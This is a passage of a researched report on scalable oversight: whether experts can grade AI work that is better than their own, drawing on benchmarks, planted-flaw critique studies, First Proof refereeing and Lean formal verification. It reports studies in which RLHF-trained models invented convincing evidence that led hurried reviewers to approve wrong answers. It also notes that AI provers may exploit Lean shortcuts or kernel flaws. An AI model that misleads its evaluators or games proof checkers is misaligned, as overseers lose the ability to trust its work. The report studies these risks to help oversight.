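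Several choices favoured the experts. The baseline for each task was the best attempt by any of its experts (three on average), while the model's figure is an average over all its runs. The experts also spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant research before they started. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. One attempt by each of the 24 experts would cost about $219,000, which few evaluators could afford to repeat for every new set of tasks.

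Other choices favoured the models. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, though many researchers would do so at work. The tasks also had quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts never attempted the harder version.

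The transcripts show that people were still better at one skill, telling real improvements from chance variation. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. The models and the experts differed less in originality. An AI reviewer compared the final submissions with published research and found no wholly new component in either group's work.

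TasteVal gives every researcher the problem to solve, so it doesn't test how well they choose problems. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested that skill in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Results differ sharply on tests based on expert opinion. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, models choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the right answer is the one experienced researchers preferred. The best model matched their preference 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. TasteVal bases its right answers on experimental results, but TASTE's researchers judged the proposals before anyone had run the experiments, so a model that disagreed with them might sometimes have been right.

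### Can someone who loses still grade?

Experts may still be able to grade a model's work when it is better than their own. In GDPval, professionals judged every comparison that the models won. A lawyer who needs most of a day to write a brief can read two in about an hour and prefer the one a model wrote. If professionals could no longer tell good work from bad, and didn't share some irrelevant preference, the models' win rate would fall back towards 50%.

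HealthBench also separates judging an answer from writing one, because models outscored physicians on criteria that physicians wrote. It is easier to list what a good answer to an emergency should contain, with time to think and colleagues to consult, than to remember all of it while writing one.

When a model beats an expert, one expert's work becomes a poorer standard for grading. An answer key or reference solution written by a single specialist can't give full credit to a better answer, and may penalise it. Evaluators can instead pool several experts' knowledge, as the FrontierMath teams did by accident, or ask graders to compare two outputs directly. Both approaches cost more, but neither requires a grader who could have produced the better answer.

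Grading can also be unreliable where no model has outperformed an expert. The three business graders disagreed by up to 100 points about answers that nobody had compared with a person's work, perhaps more because the subject has loose standards than because the model was skilled. Epoch AI's staff, by contrast, could fault work from some of the strongest models available because they knew exactly what they wanted and could inspect how each piece was made.

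Win rates, however high, therefore can't show when human grading stops being reliable. It would be more useful to measure how often professionals pick the better of two outputs from strong models, when the better one is already known from something other than opinion. TasteVal's submissions would suit this test because each has a measured score. Researchers could show experts pairs of experimental plans without the results and count how often they choose the plan that worked. Patwardhan and colleagues' 71% figure measures only agreement, so it can't be used for this.

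## Can experts judge work they could not have produced?

Experts can often judge work they couldn't have produced, provided they can check it piece by piece in the time available. They are bad at spotting omissions and faults deep in a long document. In experiments with planted errors, people working alone missed between about a quarter and nearly three-quarters of them.

### When checking is easier than doing

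Factoring is a clear example of work that is easier to check than to produce, because one multiplication confirms an answer. Someone looking for the prime factors of 8,051 may have to try many divisions before finding 83 and 97. According to Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes is practically impossible.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. But being easy to check is part of the definition of NP, so we can't infer from the theory whether a legal brief or a research plan is easy to check too.

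If checking work is generally easier than producing it, people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's research on this problem, says that people are not good at finding all the bugs in code. He expects them to find it much easier to confirm a bug that a model has pointed out. As AI systems improve, experts may lose the ability to find faults in their outputs long before they lose the ability to confirm them.

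How easy it is to check work also depends on which property matters. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build, although people can quickly see whether it works. People can't see whether the site has a security hole, because that depends on everything an attacker might try.

The argument is weakest for omissions. A 60-page report on a drug's safety could describe 80 trials accurately but leave out the one large trial that found serious harm. A reviewer could check every sentence and find nothing wrong. To notice the gap, the reviewer would have to already know about the missing trial or search the literature again, and that search is most of the work of writing the report.

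### What makes checking hard

Length is the most obvious difficulty. *DeepFact* describes its researchers' own attempt to check AI-written research reports. One report could contain hundreds of factual claims, and a hard claim could take hours to check. The researchers' attention also faded as they worked through a report.

Reviewers therefore tend to check a sample, which works poorly when errors are rare. If a report makes 200 claims and a reviewer checks 20 at random, the chance of catching a single false claim is at most 10%. With five false claims, the chance of catching at least one is about 41%. Better models make fewer errors, so spot checks will catch a smaller share of the reports that still contain errors.

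Reviewers find it hard to question an assumption that the work never states. A sales forecast may assume, without saying so, that a supplier's prices will stay fixed, even though every formula in the spreadsheet is right. Reviewers can also miss an error because they haven't thought of an alternative. If a diagnosis fits all of a patient's symptoms, a doctor will reject it only after thinking of another disease that fits them better.

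When a report relies on specialised sources, fewer experts are suited to review it. In the *DeepFact* trial, specialists in one branch of language-model research were slower and made more mistakes when they checked a report on a neighbouring branch. Adding reviewers helped less than expected because people slightly outside their speciality often deferred to the first reviewer, which raises agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

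A persuasive source can also mislead people who can do the task themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

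### OpenAI's experiments with planted flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They paid people to write some summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and to record the flaw. Other people then listed every flaw they could find, with no time limit.

These reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they also saw criticisms written by a model. The original writers judged 73% of the criticisms reviewers made without the model's help to be valid, and 71% of those made with it, so the reviewers weren't simply accepting bad criticisms from the model.

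The reviewers weren't specialists, and they were told to read only as much of the text as they needed. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested more qualified people on code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, then reviewed the altered programs. They could run the code and look things up, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each item.

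CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise code, and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. They thought that better reviewers surely existed.

CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors who started from its criticisms and removed the bad ones caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. This fits Leike's argument that people are better at confirming faults than finding them.

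The planted bugs may have made the contractors look worse than they were, because whoever planted them tried to make them hard to find. McAleese and colleagues also used natural bugs, but only ones that a reviewer had already caught, which makes people look better than they are. Neither set shows how many natural bugs no reviewer catches.

### When training rewards approval

Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly or that a program predicts they would rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to spot. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program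 the model wrote.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers. In the first of the two reading experiments, people's verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests the students wrote.

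The time limit explains part of this. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, and would take about 15 minutes to read at a normal pace. Readers had three minutes, so they could not read a whole passage and had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

The training was also flawed, according to *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll on the blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In the reading experiments, the program that supplied the rewards never had access to the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. The model was given too short an extract to work out the answers to about 87% of the questions. When Chandna and his co-authors fixed these problems in one experiment and switched to a newer model, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during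 training.

They didn't repeat the human part of the study, and the measurements from that part still show that people in a hurry approve many persuasive wrong answers. But the study is weak evidence that ordinary feedback training makes models misleading.

### Experiments since 2025

Few recent experiments have tested qualified experts on AI work whose correctness the researchers already knew. A larger study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used online workers with no special training in fact-checking. They judged 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker. After more practice, workers from the same pool reached 82.7%, so a low score doesn't always mean people have reached their limit.

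*DeepFact* comes closest to a test of experts. The researchers recruited doctoral students who had published in fields such as control theory and public health. AI systems wrote research reports on questions the students had posed about their own specialities, and each student picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. Among the claims to be checked, the researchers hid 143 with known answers, 120 of which were false. Students had to pass this hidden test to receive full pay.

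The students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%), although they reported high confidence. They caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 false claims (53% to 73%), depending on how many of the 23 true claims they judged correctly. They may not have expected so many false claims, since only 27% of the other claims lacked support.

The students then reviewed the verdicts and reasons of three AI fact-checkers, each stronger than the last, and their accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%. In the first round, students accepted the AI's correction 80% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and kept their verdict 83% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong. When both had been wrong, the student's verdict always stayed wrong. Some of the improvement may have come from checking the same claims four times, because no comparison group rechecked them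 without AI.

When experts checked the output of *EduPanel* (2026), an AI system that rates teaching videos, they caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct output. They rarely changed their own ratings, even when they had spotted a problem in the AI's.

A randomised trial in cardiology gave more encouraging results. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported that 6.5% of responses from AMIE, Google's medical AI, contained clinically significant fabrications. The cardiologists usually noticed them, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they worked with the model. They described many of the fabrications as mild, such as an assumption about a patient's sex. The 6.5% figure excludes any fabrications they missed.

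None of these experiments tested experts on output from models as strong as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder to see, so the catch rates above may not apply to them.

Experts who don't know the right answer may still know that some answers are wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such verdicts to estimate a model's accuracy. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a rare illness may be able to rule out heart disease. If experts rule out one wrong option at random on each multiple-choice question, then on average:

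accuracy = 1 − (number of options − 1) × share of answers that experts ruled out

If a model chooses the option an expert has ruled out on 10% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%. But experts will tend to rule out the most obviously wrong option, which a strong model rarely chooses, so the estimate may be too high.

### Chess and Go

Chess has already moved from human to machine grading. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, and the commercial program Deep Fritz beat his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006. The same year, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko published *Computer Analysis of World Chess Champions*, which used a program called Crafty to grade the champions' play in title matches. They measured how much worse Crafty rated each move than the move it rated highest. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the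 smallest average difference.

Critics objected that the chess program Crafty played worse than the champions it was grading. In a 2008 follow-up study, Guid, Bratko and Aritz Pérez found that the ranking stayed much the same when Crafty searched fewer moves ahead, which made it weaker still. A grader can therefore rank players stronger than itself if it grades enough moves and its mistakes don't favour one player's style. Style could have skewed the ranking because Capablanca liked simple positions that offered fewer chances to go wrong, so Guid and Bratko also estimated how difficult each player's positions were.

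Chess engines are now far stronger than any person, and players routinely use them to grade human games. Computers have also exposed mistakes that experts shared. Masters long believed that two bishops couldn't usually beat a lone knight. In the 1980s the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a computer to work out every position with those pieces and proved that the bishops usually win, though it may take more than 60 moves. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, one commentator thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be one of the best moves of the match.

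Chess masters can still confirm many of an engine's evaluations. If an engine rejects a move because it loses a piece four turns later, a master can play through those turns and see the loss. If the engine rates one quiet move slightly above another after examining millions of positions, the master usually has to trust the rating. People can also see some things that programs miss. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, beat a top program in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding its stones, which the program failed to recognise as a threat.

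Chess and Go are unusually favourable cases because every game ends in a result. Developers could prove that an engine was stronger by having it play thousands of games, without asking a master to approve its moves. A side with a good legal brief can lose for reasons unrelated to the brief's quality, and a research plan may take years to succeed or fail. Where results are slow or mostly due to luck, evaluators can't establish in this way that an AI grader is better than the experts.

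### A test for the loss of grading ability

Researchers could detect the loss of grading ability by giving experts a mixture of correct and subtly wrong outputs, after establishing by some other route which are which. That route might be a computer-checked proof, a thorough set of software tests, an experimental result that the experts haven't seen, or an error that the researchers planted. The test would work like this:

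1. Collect correct and wrong outputs from a weaker and a stronger model on the same tasks. Use the models' own mistakes where possible, because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot.
2. Mix the outputs into the experts' normal work without revealing how many are wrong.
3. Ask each expert for a verdict, and for the probability that it is right, after 30 minutes and again after two hours. Pay them in a way that rewards honest probabilities. Wen and colleagues discouraged answers of 50%, so their confidence figures can't be read as probabilities.
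4. Show the experts a list of alleged faults, some real and some invented, and ask which are real.

Let *c* be the catch rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that experts reject, and let *f* be the share of correct outputs that they also reject. Then:

measured failure rate = f + (c − f) × true error rate

If two models have the same *c* and the same *f*, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by *c* − *f*. When *c* equals *f*, the verdicts carry no information. For the experts who checked *EduPanel*, *c* − *f* was 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34. Graders with those rates would measure a true 10-point gap as 3.4 points, and would need roughly nine times as many outputs as perfect graders to detect it.

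A bigger sample can't fix a comparison between two models if one model's mistakes are more convincing than the other's. Suppose experts wrongly reject 10% of correct outputs from both models. Model A is wrong 30% of the time and experts catch 80% of its errors, so its measured failure rate is 31%. Model B is wrong 35% of the time but experts catch only 40% of its errors, so its measured failure rate is 20.5%. Model B looks much better even though it is wrong more often. The clearest warning sign is therefore that experts catch a smaller share of errors as models get stronger.

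The other measurements help to explain a low catch rate:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The catch rate rises with more time | Experts can still grade, but at a higher cost |
| More time doesn't help, but experts can tell real faults from invented ones | Experts can't find the faults alone and may grade well with a good critic |
| Experts can't tell real faults from invented ones | Experts can no longer grade this work, even with a critic |
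| Experts are unsure when they are wrong | They know which outputs to pass to someone else |
| Experts are confident when they are wrong | Ordinary grading would give no sign of the problem |

If three experts each spent two hours on every output, testing 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs from each of two models would take 2,400 hours and cost $240,000 at $100 an hour. Each catch rate would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test could detect a large drop in the catch rate between models but not a small one.

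The test would be most useful in fields with no proofs, experiments or other independent check, but those are also the fields where it is hardest to run. Researchers there would have to rely on planted errors, and they can plant only the kinds of mistake that someone already knows how to recognise.

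## Can a proof checker replace the expert reader?

A proof checker can replace the expert reader only in judging whether a proof of a precisely stated theorem is correct. People still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they meant to prove, whether it matters and who deserves credit for it. Experts also have to read any proof that an AI writes only in prose, which takes hours even when the proof cost a few dollars to produce.

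### Refereeing prose proofs

First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, tests how well AI systems prove research-level results. Its problems come from mathematicians who have solved them but not yet published the solutions. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains the first ten problems, which the organisers released in February 2026 and invited the public to try. They set no grading scheme. Two correct proofs of the same result can look nothing alike, so a grader can't just compare an answer with the author's proof, and the organisers thought only a human expert could judge whether an answer was correct.

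Some of the AI solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", Harvard University reported. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the organiser Mohammed Abouzaid describes mistakes that nobody who understood the vocabulary would make. A referee who takes fluent technical language as a sign of competence will therefore trust these proofs too much.

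For the second batch, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and recruited 30 referees, three for each of ten new problems. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the grading, which took place in June. One system returned nothing on one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. The organisers hid which system had written which solution, and two or three referees put each one into one of four categories:

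- **Essentially flawless:** any complaints are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** an expert could readily correct the errors.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but repairing the proof would take significant effort.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

Referees who hesitated between minor and major revisions had to ask themselves whether they would trust another expert's correction without seeing it. The editors then gave each solution a single verdict. They passed 17 (5 as flawless and 12 with minor revisions), asked for major revisions to 3 and rejected 19.

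#### How closely the referees agreed

The editors' written summaries spell out each referee's recommendation for 24 of the 39 solutions. The referees chose the same category for 22 of those 24 (92%). Across the 24 solutions, about 52% of recommendations were to reject, 27% were for minor revisions, 15% for major revisions and 6% for no changes. Referees who chose at random in those proportions would agree about 37% of the time, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.87:

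(0.92 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.87

Both times the referees disagreed, they chose neighbouring categories. They differed once over whether a correct solution needed minor revisions, and once over whether to reject a flawed solution or ask for major revisions. They agreed in all 24 cases on whether the solution should pass.

Kappa was about 0.42 for the professionals in GDPval and between 0.35 and 0.4 for the physicians in HealthBench. First Proof's figure is somewhat inflated, because its referees met in one place for two days and could ask each other clarifying questions about the mathematics. The editors may also have been more likely to report individual recommendations when everyone agreed. Even if the referees had split on all 15 other solutions, they would still have been unanimous on 56% of the total.

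Referees can often point to something specific that settles whether a proof is correct. One solution rested on a false lemma, and its reviewers constructed a counterexample. All three reviewers of another solution noticed that it quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it was supposed to prove and attributed that theorem to a paper that doesn't contain it.

Other flaws were harder to judge. One solution relied on a "fact" that the cited papers did not establish. The referees spent a lot of time on it and decided it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. Another solution, to a problem about random processes, claimed that a property held everywhere when the cited result guaranteed it only almost everywhere. The editors thought a non-expert would find that error hard to isolate.

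The solutions also tended to explain routine steps in great detail and difficult ones too briefly. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the editors, told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that referees had noticed this unusual "texture". Human authors usually spend more space on the hard parts, which shows a referee where to look, so the reversed pattern slows checking.

High agreement among referees doesn't show how many errors they all missed. First Proof could estimate this by translating the solutions that passed into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and counting how many needed real repairs.

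#### What a wrong proof costs its readers

If all 30 referees worked for both days of the grading meeting, they spent about 480 hours on 39 solutions, or about 12 hours per solution. At the $100 an hour assumed in earlier estimates, grading would have cost about $1,200 per solution. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted all ten problems for $117.

In October the organisers tested five systems on a third batch of ten problems, and 30 referees again met for two days. This time the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). Its chart groups the average scores into bands from above 0.6 down to −0.6 or below.

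First Proof (2026) introduced the negative scores so that systems would give no answer in preference to a wrong one, which wastes its readers' time. Suppose a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. A system whose proof is correct with probability *p* can then expect a score of:

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A system gains by submitting a proof only if *p* is above 50%. In the second batch, a system lost nothing by submitting a bad proof. Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some of the October problems unanswered.

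OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of the 10 problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a program academics built to call Astra and other models many times and check their work, solved 9 for $1,888. Every answer from Kimi K3, the one open-weight model (one that anyone can download), contained major errors.

Astra cost less than a third of what ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had cost in June, but the referees' work cost nearly as much as before. They had at most 50 solutions to read, from five systems on ten problems, so they still spent about ten hours on each. On these assumptions, checking one of Astra's solutions cost more than 250 times as much as producing it.

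### What Lean checks

The proof checker Lean removes most of the reading an expert would otherwise do to check a proof. A formal proof in Lean contains definitions, a theorem and an argument, all written in Lean's language. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It applies the same test to every step, however long the proof is.

Lean will process some files that fall short of a proof. The writer can put "sorry" in place of a missing step, or assume what they need as a new axiom. They can also use a command called native_decide, which accepts the result of running a compiled program, so anyone relying on the proof has to trust the compiler as well as Lean's kernel. *h1* (2026) compared its AI prover with another and threw out every proof that used this command, which removed 35 of the other prover's accepted proofs across nine runs.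 *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (Gyevnár and DeDeo, 2026) points out that AI systems may even exploit flaws in the kernel itself.

People can guard against most of this by banning such shortcuts and rerunning the check independently. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research* that a kernel's approval establishes only that a formal statement follows from the declared axioms and libraries. It doesn't show whether the statement means what its author intended, which is a harder problem. For example, subtracting natural numbers in Lean never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that looks like a known conjecture but is much easier to prove, or is false.

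### Is it the right theorem?

Mistakes like this turn up regularly. *h1* proved eight open mathematical statements from a public collection of conjectures written in Lean, but first had to correct the collection's version of two of them. One of the two was about a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. The collection's version measured a property of the graph itself, while the original conjecture measured it on the complement, where joined pairs of points become unjoined and unjoined pairs become joined.

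*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a study of 100 conjectures, 13 of which the researchers formalised. Two of the "solutions" proved only a weaker statement that the researchers had written by accident. The researchers counted both as failures.

These rates, 2 in 8 and 2 in 13, probably overstate how often formal statements are wrong. Open problems are hard, but a mistranslated version may be easy to prove or refute, so anyone who works through a collection with an AI prover will tend to come across the mistranslated problems first. Faulty questions accumulate in hard benchmarks for a similar reason.

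Checking a formal statement is much less work than checking a proof, but somebody qualified still has to do it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

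The other 58%, about 216 solutions, had no complete Lean proof. Refereeing them would take about 2,600 hours at 12 hours each, the pace of First Proof's second batch. A general pool of mathematicians could do hardly any of that work, because each solution needs specialists in its own field. For the roughly 156 solutions with a Lean proof, a specialist could tell whether the problem was solved by reading only the Lean statement and the definitions it depends on.

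### Is it the same proof?

A formal proof can also be correct while the prose proof published with it is wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time, and published a paper with a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) accepts that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but argues that it doesn't guarantee the argument in OpenAI's paper is correct.

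They use school algebra to demonstrate the problem. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra this true claim with a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the original proof was wrong.

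They found real mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its derivatives, given bounds on a second function and its derivatives. The paper needs four more derivatives of the second function than of the first, while the matching Lean theorem needs five. The counts differ because the two proofs sum different infinite series. The terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³ in the paper but with the fourth power in Lean, which requires the extra derivative. Elsewhere, a bound on the effect of pressure has a different formula and a different proof in the two versions.

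These differences don't cast doubt on the main theorem, because Lean checked a complete argument that uses the weaker, five-derivative version of the lemma. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's stronger version, or to learn from the paper why the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues say the stronger version needs ordinary peer review, but they do not claim it is wrong.

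They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because mathematical prose can be ambiguous in unlimited ways. This result is about all possible texts, so a specialist can still compare one lemma with one piece of code, and AI can help. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in that lemma, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes, which they could then confirm in the code.

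A separate dispute was over which theorem the million-dollar Millennium Prize was for, which Lean can't settle. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett writes that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole.

#### An audit of ten proofs

The most detailed record of people checking formally verified AI mathematics concerns ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. An AI model found the arguments, people prepared the papers with AI help, and the model then wrote the Lean versions. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments of individual chapters, each covering one of the results, and found no confirmed error in any main result.

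The record is weaker than it sounds, because three chapters had only one assessment each and many assessments covered only part of an argument. One reviewer, for example, recalculated the key constant in Chapter 1 but did not rederive every estimate behind it. Sienicki and Sienicki were also judging a review project they had taken part in.

One of the two reviewers of Chapter 8, which is on a conjecture about the volume of convex shapes, recommended minor revisions. The other did not find a counterexample but recommended major revisions because several steps were too compressed for anyone to verify independently. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as incompletely verified. That uncertainty is about the prose, since the Lean files list no gaps in the main formal results.

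In Chapter 6, an early review wrongly reported that a formula used the probability of success where it needed the probability of failure. The paper's formula correctly marked failure with a bar over a symbol, but software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The reviewer's objection was sound for the altered formula, and someone had to check the original page to see that the paper was right. The reviewer was a careful expert who made a grading error for a reason unrelated to mathematical skill.

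Later research tested some results in another way. One mathematician proved a stronger version of the main theorem in Chapter 7, on the difficulty of finding the closest point in a grid. If both papers use the same definitions, the stronger theorem implies OpenAI's. For Chapter 4, another researcher independently found a pair of objects that disprove a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. This confirms that the conjecture is false, but not OpenAI's larger claim of an infinite family of counterexamples. In both cases, somebody had to compare exactly what each theorem covers.

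### Benchmarks without an answer key

Proof checkers and similar programs also let researchers test models on questions that nobody can answer yet. A benchmark made of these questions has no answer key, so it can't contain wrong reference answers like those that experts later corrected in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 4.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, for example, has a separate checking program for each problem. Suppose a mathematician wants a network of 100 points with some rare property that no known network has. Finding one may take years, but a program can test any candidate in seconds. If no such network exists, a model could prove that and still get no credit, because the program can only test networks. Solved problems leave the set, so a count of them is more informative than a percentage score.

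*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses Lean instead, so a model can earn credit by either proving or disproving a conjecture. The problems were posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Models work without human help and can spend up to $300 on each problem, or $20,400 on the whole set.

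GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. With so few problems, Astra's true success rate on problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%.

The fixed list gives the number of attempts as well as successes. Most announcements of AI mathematics give only the successes, though OpenAI's October release gave both. Leech and colleagues report that it contained 372 results from about 4,000 problems and that 63% of those results were full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. That is higher than Astra's 3%, but the two figures come from different problems and budgets, and they differ by less than the uncertainty in the smaller test.

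Wrong formal statements are another form of benchmark error, and they remain a risk when Lean grades the proofs. People can manage the risk with little work by checking the statement of each problem that a model solves, which for FrontierMath Erdős so far means two statements. This would catch mistakes that made a problem too easy but miss those that made one harder than the original, because models would keep failing the problem and nobody would have a reason to check its statement.

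### Credit, importance and explanation

Lean does not check whose ideas a proof uses. Three systems in First Proof's second batch solved a problem from Richard Schwartz, a geometer at Brown University, by adapting a proof he had already published for a similar problem. Two of the solutions reused his labels for points in the diagram without citing his paper. The editors thought a journal would probably have rejected one of these immediately if a person had submitted it. All three solutions still passed, because the rules did not let referees rate a correct, comprehensible proof lower than "minor revisions".

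Citation had improved by October, when referees judged it adequate in 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. Disputes about credit can also go beyond citations. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that, before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, mathematicians were spreading rumours about where it had come from. OpenAI denied all the allegations. Resolving a dispute like that would require records of how people and models found the proof.

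Judging originality requires a specialist's knowledge of earlier work in the field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and he found the solutions deeply creative. Another mathematician, Tim Santens, singled out a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had considered such a result science fiction. A proof checker tests only whether a proof is valid, so it would treat that result the same way as a routine lemma. FrontierMath Erdős doesn't need people to mark its answers, but Bloom still had to decide which problems were worth asking.

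Explanation is the weakest part of AI-written mathematics. In First Proof's third batch, a third of ProofCouncil's solutions averaged a negative score for exposition, although the system solved 9 of the 10 problems. In the second batch, a reviewer said one correct solution followed the author's strategy with its "conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

Formal proofs may have the same weakness. Gyevnár and DeDeo replayed the history of nine large human projects in Lean and, at each step, asked an AI agent to make the next change. Between 59% and 92% of the definitions the agents modified contained a gap marked "sorry", compared with 19% of those people modified. People also removed old material at least eight times as often as the agents did, and worked more on the densely connected middle of a proof. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, so newer ones may behave differently.

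An agent that mostly fills gaps in a proof will eventually complete it, but does little of the reorganising that helps a reader see why the proof works. The proof checker Lean would accept a tangled version as readily as a clear one. Mathematicians can tell the difference by reading both, and their judgement is the one that counts because explanations are meant for people to understand.

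## Can AI graders and critics stand in for experts?

AI graders can replace experts at comparing a final answer with a sound answer key, as long as the grader is capable enough in the subject. They are less reliable at marking proofs, and they have done little better than chance at choosing between research proposals. AI critics, which look for specific faults, are more useful because a person can check each fault they report.

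Evaluators want AI graders partly because expert panels are hard to reassemble. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts graded models' answers to executive decision tasks. The paper warns that adding newer models would eventually mean repeating the whole study, because the organisers lose access to the original experts. An AI judge can grade a new model's answers on the day the model comes out. But *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which helped to popularise AI judges, cautioned that the scores these judges give to single answers may shift when the judge changes.

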